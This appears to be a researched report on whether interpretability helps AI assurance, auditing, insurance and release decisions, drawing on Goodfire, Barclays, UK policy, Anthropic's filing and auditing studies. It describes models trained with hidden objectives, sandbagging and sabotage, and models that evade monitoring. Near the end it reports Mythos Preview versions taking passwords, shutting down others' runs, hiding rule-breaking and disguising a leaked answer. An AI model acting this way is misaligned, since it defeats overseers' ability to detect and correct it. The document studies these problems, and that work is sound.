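| AI insurance | A company that sells or uses AI | Payment after certain losses | Behavioural tests and paperwork |

### Interpretability as an engineering tool

Goodfire started with $7 million from investors. Less than a year after its founding, it raised another $50 million from investors including Anthropic, according to its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026 the company announced a further $150 million, according to Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026), bringing the total for the three rounds to $207 million. Investors evidently expect a market for interpretability, but these sums don't show how much customers already pay for it.

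Goodfire's main product, which it calls a "model design environment", lets a team study what a model has learned, change the model's behaviour and monitor it in use. Goodfire's own researchers use it too. The version on sale, Silico, includes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on the customer's model, according to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*. Goodfire's named customers include the Arc Institute, whose model Evo 2 learned from DNA, and the Japanese internet company Rakuten, which used probes to spot personal information in messages.

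Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* advertises two results. In one project, feedback from a model's internals led it to propose about 30 per cent more viable candidate materials with the desired properties. In another, Goodfire's method cost about a ninetieth as much per intervention as using a second language model to judge the outputs, with no loss on standard benchmarks. These are the seller's own figures, and a customer's savings would depend on the task.

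The materials project has little to do with trust, because a laboratory can test the candidates without knowing how the model found them. If it gets 130 good candidates instead of 100, it has a better product. This fits the argument that interpretability speeds up AI by improving it, which doesn't require anyone to be misled.

The second result suggests that interpretability could speed deployment by making safeguards cheaper, a possibility the critics rarely discuss. Suppose a company wants to check a million chatbot replies a month with a judge model that costs 0.9 cents a reply, or $9,000 a month. If Goodfire's saving carried over, the checks would cost about $100 a month. A company that wanted the checks but had found them too expensive might then deploy the chatbot.

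Monitoring is the part of Goodfire's business closest to assurance. Anthropic, which does its own interpretability research, has invested in Goodfire. That investment wouldn't bias a materials project, but if Goodfire ever audited Claude, it would have a conflict of interest because it would be evaluating a shareholder's product.

### Reasons for lenders, certificates for agents

Lenders buy explanations because they are legally required to give reasons for refusals. Zest AI, for example, sells credit-scoring models to American banks and credit unions and supplies the reasons for each refusal. FinRegLab, a US research group, worked with Stanford researchers to test tools from seven such companies in 2022. Some tools identified the factors behind a refusal reliably, but no tool was best at everything. A lender therefore needs to test the tool it buys on its own model.

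This market shows explanation removing a real barrier, but most of the software uses post-hoc methods and owes little to mechanistic interpretability.

Certificates for companies can reveal even less about a model. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and what records it keeps. Anthropic obtained a certificate under it in January 2025. An auditor can confirm that a developer has a sound procedure for investigating deception without establishing whether any of its models deceive people.

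The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up that launched publicly in 2025, certifies AI agents. It combines a standard for agents, an audit against that standard and insurance. The audit includes attempts to make the agent leak data or give harmful answers, as well as a review of the vendor's policies. A business that buys a certified agent learns that the agent withstood a particular set of attacks but not why, so the business can't tell how it would handle an untested attack.

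Insurers also test AI models before selling cover for them. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through the Lloyd's of London insurance market for losses caused by faulty AI. It assesses a model first, and the policy can pay out if the model later performs much worse than it did in the assessment. An insurer mainly needs error rates to offer such a policy. An explanation of how the model works internally would help only if it predicted future errors better than past performance does.

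### The Barclays method

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025), two analysts at the British bank Barclays, applied mechanistic interpretability to trading strategies, sentiment analysis, bias and hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up). They believed this was the first such work in finance, though *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) had already discussed applications in financial services.

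The paper divides the techniques into observation, which looks for the components that contributed to an output, and intervention, which changes them, for example by turning down a feature linked to biased answers.

Many of the experiments use sparse autoencoders. If $x$ is a vector of activations, $h$ the list of features and $x'$ the copy of $x$ rebuilt from them, training makes the following total as small as possible:

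$$L(x) = \lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert h \rVert_1.$$

The first term measures how much the copy differs from the original. The second adds up the strengths of the features, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily to penalise them. This penalty pushes most features to zero.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1. One description of an activation has features that add up to 6 and a copying error of 0.2, for a total of $0.1 \times 6 + 0.2 = 0.8$. Another has features that add up to 2 and an error of 0.5, for a total of $0.1 \times 2 + 0.5 = 0.7$. Training leads to the second because its total is lower, although it is less accurate as well as easier to read. A bank that monitored only the features could miss something in the part of the activation that the copy leaves out.

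The features also need names. The approach the paper describes uses another AI model to generate a label, such as "references to London", from the texts on which a feature is most active. A compliance officer who sees a feature called "credit risk" is therefore relying on an AI-generated label that may be wrong. If the feature also responds to any mention of a regulator, for example, the label will mislead the officer.

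Tatsat and Shater particularly emphasize how the techniques can "help unlock interpretability requirements for regulatory and compliance purposes". Critics worry about this route to deployment, in which a technical result helps a bank persuade its regulator. Whether the bank's argument would be justified depends on whether the features describe the model accurately enough for the proposed use.

Judging by the published evidence, the method is still at the research stage. The experiments used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and Gemma, a family of models from Google. Anyone can download both, so the analysts could read their activations, which a bank can't do with a closed model. The paper calls mechanistic interpretability "not yet widely adopted", and the views in it aren't necessarily the bank's. In an October 2026 podcast from the trade publication Risk.net, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat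 on AI explainability*, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) introduced the two analysts' work as a method for monitoring AI. That description suggests an interest in monitoring systems in use, but it isn't evidence that Barclays monitors any system this way.

If a bank did use such a monitor, it might save staff time. For example, a language model might write 100,000 customer summaries a month, of which 100 contain a serious error. If the monitor caught 90 of the errors and raised false alarms on 1 per cent of the sound summaries, staff would have 1,089 summaries to review, and about one in twelve would have a serious error. That would be tedious, but far easier than reading all 100,000, so a bank that insisted on human review could now afford to deploy the model. Ten serious errors would still reach customers each month, and the bank would have to decide whether to accept that.

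### Certificates as adoption policy

In its Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap, published in September 2025, the British government promoted independent checking, or assurance, both as a way to get more organisations to use AI and as an industry worth developing. Government research had counted 524 companies supplying AI assurance in Britain and estimated that they contributed about £1 billion to the economy. In the roadmap, the government promised £11 million for new assurance techniques, and a consortium to work on a code of ethics and a skills framework for the profession.

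It also recognised that the industry wasn't ready to do everything the government hoped it would. Buyers find it hard to judge the quality of assurance, and assurers often can't get the information they need about the systems they assess. An assurer without access to a model's internals can't provide white-box evidence, however good the available tools are.

The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), published on the government's website in July, explicitly links certificates to the speed of adoption. British financial firms each validate the AI models they buy, so many repeat much the same work. The plan recommends that the industry set up a voluntary scheme in which a qualified assessor checks a supplier's model against agreed standards, perhaps for transparency, cybersecurity, reliability and data protection. Regulators might then accept the certificate as "baseline due diligence"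 by any firm that uses the model.

Each firm would stay responsible for managing the risks of its own use. The certificate would replace many of the questionnaires and documents that firms now prepare separately. According to the plan, this should cut costs and speed up safe adoption. Regulators might later count a model's certification towards some of their requirements for managing model risk.

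The proposal would lower a barrier caused by duplicated paperwork rather than opacity. Suppose five banks each spend six weeks checking the same model. A single six-week assessment would save 24 weeks of work, even if the assessor learned no more than the banks would have. Interpretability could contribute to the transparency standard, but the scheme could work without it. The plan compares the scheme to SOC 2, a common report in which an accountant examines how a company protects its customers' data.

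Duplicated checks have some value, because one bank may notice what another misses. If each of the five banks independently has a 30 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw, the chance that all five miss it is $0.7^5$, or about 17 per cent. A central assessor with a 60 per cent chance of finding the flaw, twice that of any one bank, would still miss it 40 per cent of the time, and all five banks would then deploy the model with a certificate.

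This comparison overstates how well the present system works. Banks often ask suppliers similar questions and get the same documents, so they are likely to miss the same flaws. A bank that does find one may not tell the others. The plan separately proposes a shared record of AI incidents and near misses that doesn't name the firms involved, which would help with this. If the record identified the models, it could also show how often certified ones fail.

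The plan gives the assurance scheme medium priority. It gives high priority to clearer guidance from regulators, because firms keep asking how general rules, such as those on explainability and accountability, apply to generative AI. Banks and supervisors described similar uncertainty in the Project Noor workshops.

### Does interpretability earn developers money?

In October 2026, eighteen months after Amodei promised to use interpretability for commercial advantage, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The filing shows how the company presents itself to potential investors.

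The first page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives safety a prominent place and presents it as a matter of governance. It explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' financial interests. It also describes a trust, run by people with no financial stake in the company, that elects most of the board. The reassurance it offers investors rests on who controls the company, which they can check without understanding a neural network.

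The risk section, which fills about 94 of roughly 300 pages, is much less comforting (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". These warnings suggest that Anthropic is not trying to convince investors that it has solved the problem of understanding its models.

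But companies have a legal reason to emphasize risks in such filings, since investors can sue over risks they leave out. The warnings therefore don't show that Anthropic is equally frank with its customers. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks even the filing understates the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he argues that it also understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, to make it look like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic expects some investors to see a strong commitment to safety as a cost.

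In its IPO filing, Anthropic presents its reputation for safety as a risk, warning that its position could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Some of this has already happened. Anthropic refused to let the US armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using them. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand more protection in their contracts.

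A reputation for safety can therefore lose sales as well as win them. But the lost government business resulted from limits on how customers could use the models, so it isn't evidence about whether interpretability attracts buyers.

Revenue also provides little evidence about whether interpretability helps sell AI systems. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 per cent more than in the previous quarter. He calls that disappointing by the company's standards, and he blames the practical quality of its models compared with its rivals' and customers' concerns about how long it keeps data from its Fable model. If he is right, buyers were responding to performance and data handling. Anthropic still had its interpretability research during this period, and it didn't prevent the slowdown.

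Better evidence would be a customer saying that interpretability changed its decision. Neither the filing's front page nor these accounts of it includes such a statement. Rakuten comes closest, but it bought probes as a tool for detecting personal information, rather than choosing a chatbot because the developer could explain it.

Interpretability may still help Anthropic by supporting its general reputation, which is harder to measure. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement criticizing the gap between the company's "safety" branding and its efforts to build AI that improves itself. The critics evidently think the branding works, or they would have less reason to attack it just before the share sale. The sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*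 (2026). We can't tell from the share price whether investors believed the branding or cared only about growth.

### When the seller pays the auditor

A developer that pays for an audit usually chooses the auditor, the questions and how much of the findings to publish. Critics call it "audit-washing" when a narrow or vague audit gives a company credit for more than the auditor checked. In a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, a US policy organisation, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned that badly defined audits of algorithms could do this.

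In a well-known example from January 2021, HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, publicised an outside audit as evidence that its assessments were fair. The auditor had examined only assessments for early-career jobs, but an employer who read the announcement could easily have thought that the whole product had passed. This could happen even if the auditor was honest, because the company wrote the announcement.

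A certifier paid by the companies it certifies may still reject bad products to protect the value of its certificate, so theory doesn't settle how much the payment matters. Better evidence comes from an experiment in another field, pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own auditors. In the experiment, reported in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and remeasured a sample of their readings. The auditors became about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and those factories cut their pollution.

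The experiment changed several things at once, so the repeat measurements may have contributed as much to the improvement as the payments did. Repeat measurements are also harder to make for AI. An inspector can measure a chimney's smoke again with another instrument, but there is no agreed instrument for measuring deception in a language model. A second auditor is therefore less likely to prove that an AI auditor's verdict was too generous.

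Defenders of paid assurance reply that buyers punish auditors who mislead them, which is sometimes true. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, and it lost its clients and fell apart after Enron collapsed in 2001. But the three main credit rating agencies, which bond issuers paid for ratings, still dominate their business even though they gave their highest grades to mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis.

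Buyers can punish a certifier for a bad audit only if they notice the failure, connect it to the audit and can switch to another certifier. A certified agent that often sends refunds to the wrong people would soon embarrass its certifier, but one that leaks a little confidential data might never do so, because nobody would find out. Where regulators accept one scheme's certificate, as the British plan suggests they might, a bank has a reason to keep using that scheme even after a failure.

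Insurers have a more direct reason than auditors to assess an AI agent accurately, because they may have to pay claims if they pass a faulty one. An auditor who makes the same mistake keeps the fee. Insurers' tests should therefore be more trustworthy than a certificate the seller has paid for, at least for the losses the policy covers.

The policy's limit caps the insurer's financial incentive to find flaws. If a policy pays at most $5 million and the model has a hidden flaw that could cause $500 million of damage, the insurer would save at most $5 million by finding it, 1 per cent of the possible damage. In its filing, Anthropic warns of the extreme case, a catastrophic AI incident that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, may have the capacity to cover.

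## Tests of how well interpretability finds problems in models

Even an honest auditor with its own money at stake will pass a faulty model if its tools can't detect the fault. Researchers measure what the tools can detect by planting a fault in a model and having people or AI agents search for it. Interpretability has helped find some of these faults, but simpler methods often find as many or more.

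### Anthropic's auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues reported the best-known test of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). They gave a version of Claude the hidden goal of pleasing the automated graders used in training. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), Marks's team first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases that these graders supposedly have, such as a liking for film recommendations or needless decimal places. They then trained it to act on these biases and to hide the reason.

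Four teams searched for the goal without knowing what it was, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Amodei wrote that some teams made productive use of interpretability tools. But one model and four teams are too few to separate what the tools contributed from what the data did.

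Access to training data would probably help auditors less with a real fault. The invented documents described the biases explicitly, but a goal that arises by accident may not appear in any document. The researchers had also trained the game's sparse autoencoder on those documents, which an outside auditor could rarely do.

Unlike people, AI agents can play the game repeatedly, because they can start each time without knowing the answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers had agents with chat, data-search and interpretability tools do this. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the goal 13 per cent of the time, often failing because it fixated on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 per cent. Interpretability and data search were key to winning, but the researchers had developed the agents on this same game, so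 the results may overstate how well they perform.

The 2025 replication gives better evidence that looking inside a model can reveal things that questioning it misses. Its researchers planted the same goal in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and trained it not to confess. Simple questioning then revealed almost nothing. A standard autoencoder, which had not been trained on the invented documents, had one feature that became active when the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or by adding a decimal place. However, the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers also already knew which biases to look for, and they aren't sure the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

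### White-box tools against simpler ones

*AuditBench* tests far more faults, using 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigates a model and makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. All three were black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. A second AI wrote many varied prompts, and the agent read the responses. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models to audit, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on models trained more strongly against confession.

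In one model with a subtle scepticism about AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with each of two black-box tools. In another model, which cheated on coding tests, the autoencoder picked out features for the format of programming-contest problems. This was a useful clue, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of such clues.

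In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) suspected that white-box tools sometimes get credit for information that an auditor could obtain by asking the model. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten facts. Some models explained their rule truthfully, others described a false one, and the rest were not trained to explain themselves. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with one extra source of information, and predicted the others.

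| Information given to the agent | No trained explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model told the truth, asking it worked best. When it didn't, the most useful tool was relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact affects the model's decision. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Several of the tools that failed mostly detected which fact was present, whether or not the model used it, and probes have the same weakness.

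Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any white-box tool can add:

$$\text{gain in best possible accuracy} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} I}.$$

Here $I$ is the information, measured in nats, that the tool's output adds about the model's decision beyond what the auditor already knows from the examples and the model's explanation. If the tool adds 0.005 nats, it can raise accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. If the auditor could already have learned everything the tool shows about the decision by asking the model, $I$ is zero and the tool doesn't raise accuracy, even if its output looks impressive.

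One newer tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that these oracles matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of three tasks in which models kept a secret. In AuditBench, oracles were among the strongest white-box tools, but the best black-box tools beat them.

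In 2026 Anthropic used its auditing game to test natural language autoencoders, which also turn activations into written explanations. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation that led to dozens of odd behaviors, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The explanations can include false claims about what a model is computing. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims and improved results on auditing tasks, but they also found that training an autoencoder for longer could make it worse at some of these tasks.

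### Games with healthy models

An auditor who is told that a model has a fault can't wrongly accuse a healthy one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, gave auditors five models. Two were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than they could, and the other three were healthy.

After up to 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and deception probes, the auditors classified only one model correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three models that weren't sandbagging. The probes were more useful than the black-box methods and correctly flagged one sandbagger, but harmless quirks that the opposing team had added also triggered them. The auditors found the probes' results hard to interpret and didn't know how far to trust them.

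In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. This training sometimes improved the models that weren't sandbagging too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Developers may therefore be able to find out what a model can do by training away any sandbagging, even if they can't detect it.

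Auditors did much better when the faulty models weren't trained to hide their faults. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two that weren't saboteurs. An AI agent ran about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then correctly identified all five models within two hours. The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur and missed clear sabotage by the other two that was recorded among the thousands of transcripts.

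This audit relied on the models' behaviour and written reasoning, not their activations. It therefore shows that a developer can catch some serious faults without interpretability, but it provides little evidence about a model that conceals its sabotage or recognises the audit as a test.

### Planted faults and real ones

The way researchers plant a fault can change which tools seem to work. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the Pando models with a method that did less damage to their other abilities. The original versions had scored only 86 per cent as well as the unaltered model in ordinary conversation. The logit lens, a tool that reads a model's unfinished predictions from its middle layers, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Its poor results in *Pando* may therefore be partly due to damage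 to the test models.

Narrow training can also make the tests too easy, because it may leave traces of the planted behaviour that white-box tools can readily detect. A fault that develops gradually throughout training might leave no such traces. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the tools' benefit on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. The published success rates could therefore be higher or lower than those in a real audit, and the direction of the error probably differs between tools.

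### Why a clean result proves little

In 2025 Neel Nanda argued against his earlier view that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. He accepts that behavioural tests are limited, because a sufficiently capable deceptive model could give whatever answers its overseers wanted. But he thinks people excuse equally serious problems with interpretability. Superposition makes activations hard to separate into concepts, and every available tool describes them with some error. These problems would remain even if no model concealed its reasoning.

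The hardest task is to prove that a problem is absent. Researchers who find a feature for deception can test what it does by turning it up or down, but if they find none, they have to show that they searched every place where deception could be. Nobody knows whether understanding 99 per cent of a model would be enough, because the fault could be in the remaining 1 per cent or could arise from a combination of parts that each seem harmless.

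Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that people could ever have such a full understanding. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) compares a large model to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking every molecule. A leading model's weights can fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte. An explanation that short has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

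Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, and call the returns on its work "roughly nonexistent". In research from 2020, saliency maps barely changed when researchers replaced parts of a trained model with random values, so the maps can't have depended much on what the model had learned. DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, did one task, but their account worked less well when the question's format changed slightly. When DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on detecting harmful intent in users' messages, a simple baseline did better.

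That is too harsh, given the auditing game Anthropic had published two months earlier. Their objection is to explaining a model piece by piece, not to white-box evidence in general. They want researchers to study patterns across many neurons, which also means using a model's activations, and say that such methods can already make models more honest or harder to attack.

A developer can train a probe on examples of honest and deceptive answers without knowing how the model produces either. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that this only postpones the work of understanding the model until someone has to validate the probe. A probe that detects attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards is easy to validate, because people can read the text and check. A probe for internal deception is harder to validate, because a convincing lie and an honest mistake may look the same in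 the text. To know whether that probe was right, the developer needs either a better behavioural test or an understanding of the model's internals.

### Interpretability as one layer

Nanda thinks that no method, behavioural or internal, is likely to be highly reliable for superintelligent AI without a breakthrough, and that developers should combine several imperfect ones. Interpretability is useful in such a combination if it catches problems in models that the other methods miss.

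Suppose a behavioural test and a white-box test each miss 40 per cent of faulty models. If their failures are independent, only 16 per cent of faulty models pass both, because $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$. If both tests miss the same models, 40 per cent still pass, and the second test raises confidence without catching any more faulty models. The replication of Anthropic's game suggests that the failures can differ, since a feature tracked the planted goal in a model that did not reveal it when questioned. The AuditBench case of AI regulation suggests otherwise, because black-box tools found everything the autoencoder did and more.

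Nanda also expects interpretability to help most with AI systems that are powerful but not yet superintelligent. These may be easier to evaluate, and a monitor that catches some of their bad behaviour could still prevent a lot of harm. Even for these systems, he would probably start with methods that need fewer resources, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning.

Newer research weakens Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection that single neurons are hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues found that neurons can give as sparse a description as autoencoder features, so researchers may not need a separate, error-prone tool to get a readable description. This could reduce the errors that worry Nanda. But the finding doesn't show that the description covers rare cases, nor does it test whether anyone can find a hidden fault.

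### When a fair-looking plot is wrong

Post-hoc explanations can also be inaccurate, even for much simpler models. Insurers often show regulators and boards a partial dependence plot, which is meant to show how one fact, such as a driver's age, affects a model's predictions. The analyst sets every customer's age to 20, leaves their other details alone and averages the model's predictions. The analyst then repeats this for other ages and plots the averages as a line. If the line is flat, the model seems to ignore age.

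The averages include people who don't exist, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of driving experience, so a flat line doesn't prove that the model treats real young drivers like everyone else. A company can also deliberately make such explanations misleading. Huang and Hooker, who study insurance and statistics at UNSW and Wharton, describe research in which a claims model's plot looked neutral on age while its predictions for actual policyholders stayed largely unchanged.

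An executive who approved the model because of its plot would trust it more even though it treated customers no better. Huang and Hooker recommend comparing the model's outputs for real groups, for example by age band or location. If drivers under 25 pay £900 on average and older drivers with similar records pay £600, the insurer needs to explain the difference, whatever the plot shows. This check doesn't require access to the model's workings, but it does require customer data that an outside auditor may not have.

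### Known miss rates

*Did you lie?* (2026) reports that its main probe for detecting lies had a balanced accuracy ranging from 0.68 to 0.93 across 12 models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. If the probe were equally likely to misjudge a lie and an honest answer, its false-negative rate, the share of lies it wrongly clears, would be 32 per cent in the model where it scored lowest and 7 per cent where it scored highest.

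The share of lies a probe catches also depends on the threshold its developers set for flagging a response. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed lies. *Did you lie?* rebuilt an earlier deception probe that was supposed to have a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and could match its reported performance only by copying an apparent mismatch between the published method and the code. A buyer who reads that a probe catches most lies needs to know which threshold its developers used and how they calculated it.

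Rates for whole models are less certain. In AuditBench, an agent with the best black-box tool failed to identify the behaviour 42 per cent of the time, and a single agent in Anthropic's game failed 87 per cent of the time. In the earlier example of 100 models, 10 of them flawed, a clean report would lower the chance of a flaw from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent with a 42 per cent miss rate, but only to 8.8 per cent with an 87 per cent miss rate. Real audits may do worse, because these agents knew there was something to find.

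A perfect score on a small test doesn't show that an audit is reliable either. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor caught all three saboteur models, but an audit that missed half of all such models would still catch three in a row one time in eight. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an audit misses fewer than 5 per cent of a given kind of fault, it would have to catch 59 independent examples without a miss, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and demonstrating that with the same confidence would take nearly 3,000 examples without a miss.

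Taylor and colleagues say that their ten models, including those from a practice round, are too few to estimate detection rates for sandbagging. When deception arises by accident, researchers can't calculate a miss rate from audits alone, because they would need to know how many deceptive models had passed.

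## Anthropic's release decisions and what interpretability contributed

Anthropic searches its models for hidden problems before releasing them, and has found some. Researchers have seen signs that a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so, and signs of concealment as a model broke a rule. None of these findings appears to have stopped a release. Anthropic has kept only one recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public, mainly because it was so good at hacking.

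Anthropic reports its findings in each model's system card. One of its methods is steering, which strengthens or weakens a pattern of activations, as in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment.

| Model | White-box methods | Main findings | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Steering | More misbehaviour in some tests when researchers weakened evaluation awareness | General release |
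| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Sparse autoencoders, tracing, activation oracles | Nothing that affected the decision | General release |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Sparse autoencoders, tools that describe activations in words, steering | Unspoken suspicion of a test in about 29% of test conversations; signs of concealment in early versions | Some training fixes; release to selected partners only, mainly because of hacking skill |
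| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 2026) | Probes, tools that describe activations in words, steering | Unspoken awareness of tests and graders; signs that the model recognised some actions as off-limits | Some training fixes, but none for grader awareness; general release of Fable 5 with new safeguards |

### Early uses

Anthropic first included mechanistic interpretability in its pre-release safety tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 13 per cent of test conversations, the model mentioned that it might be in a test. When researchers weakened the activation patterns linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some tests. Anthropic released the model even though these results suggested that part of its good behaviour depended on recognising a test.

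The following February, Anthropic described the interpretability methods it tried on Claude Opus 4.6 as "practical tools" for investigating behaviour. Its overall testing showed that Opus 4.6 was better at concealing sabotage than the previous model and sometimes took risky actions without asking. Anthropic did not consider any of this serious enough to affect its decision to deploy the model.

Interpretability had little role in how the company made that decision. Specialist teams reported on the model's dangerous capabilities, and an internal team criticised their report. The chief executive and the official responsible for the company's scaling policy then chose the level of safeguards. They had to judge what the model could do, including how much AI research it could do on its own. They could no longer settle this with benchmark scores, because Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the limits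 Anthropic had set for those scores. The company relied mainly on its staff's impressions and an employee survey. A map of the model's features wouldn't have helped much, because it doesn't show how well the model does research.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic's first decision about Mythos Preview was whether to let its own staff use it. In the past, staff had got a new model as soon as routine tests showed it was ready. This time, Anthropic worried that such a capable model might damage internal systems, so it kept the model out of staff's coding tools for 24 hours while a team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick checks. In one of them, researchers weakened the model's awareness of being tested and repeated the behavioural tests. The team found no evidence of a consistent hidden goal and recommended going ahead. Staff began using the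 model on 24 February.

The review missed the worst behaviour. In internal use, early versions searched a computer's memory for passwords, published internal material and shut down other researchers' test runs. In fewer than one interaction in 100,000, a version broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic found these cases only because it monitored the model in use. It says the review missed the behaviour because it was rare and arose in long working sessions, which are hard to imitate in automated tests, and because the one-day limit led the team to focus on blatant failures.

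This comes close to what critics of interpretability fear, since a review that included white-box evidence found no problems and the company went ahead with the deployment. But without the review, staff would have had the model a day sooner and with one fewer check. The result could have done harm only by making people less careful afterwards.

People at Anthropic did become less careful in one sense, though interpretability wasn't the main reason. Anthropic says Mythos Preview seemed so reliable in tests and early use that staff gave it more access than earlier models and checked on it less often. Peltzman described the same pattern in drivers, and it appeared at Anthropic even though the company was watching for it. The company compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the experienced guide for harder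 climbs. It therefore called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released and probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk.

Anthropic based its decision about public release on other evidence. Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. It also completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other leading model had done. Anthropic gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. According to a footnote, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require this restriction.

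Anthropic says it withheld Mythos Preview "largely" because of the model's hacking skills, so worries about reckless behaviour may also have played a part. It advised partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do damage that was hard to reverse. But that advice came from incidents staff had already seen, and researchers examined the model's activations afterwards to understand them. If Mythos Preview had been mediocre at hacking but had the same activations, Anthropic would probably have released it, as it released Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

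### What the activations revealed

White-box evidence sometimes helped distinguish an accident from a cover-up. In one case Anthropic describes, an early version of Mythos Preview had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. The model submitted that answer without mentioning how it had found it, and widened its stated margin of error, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

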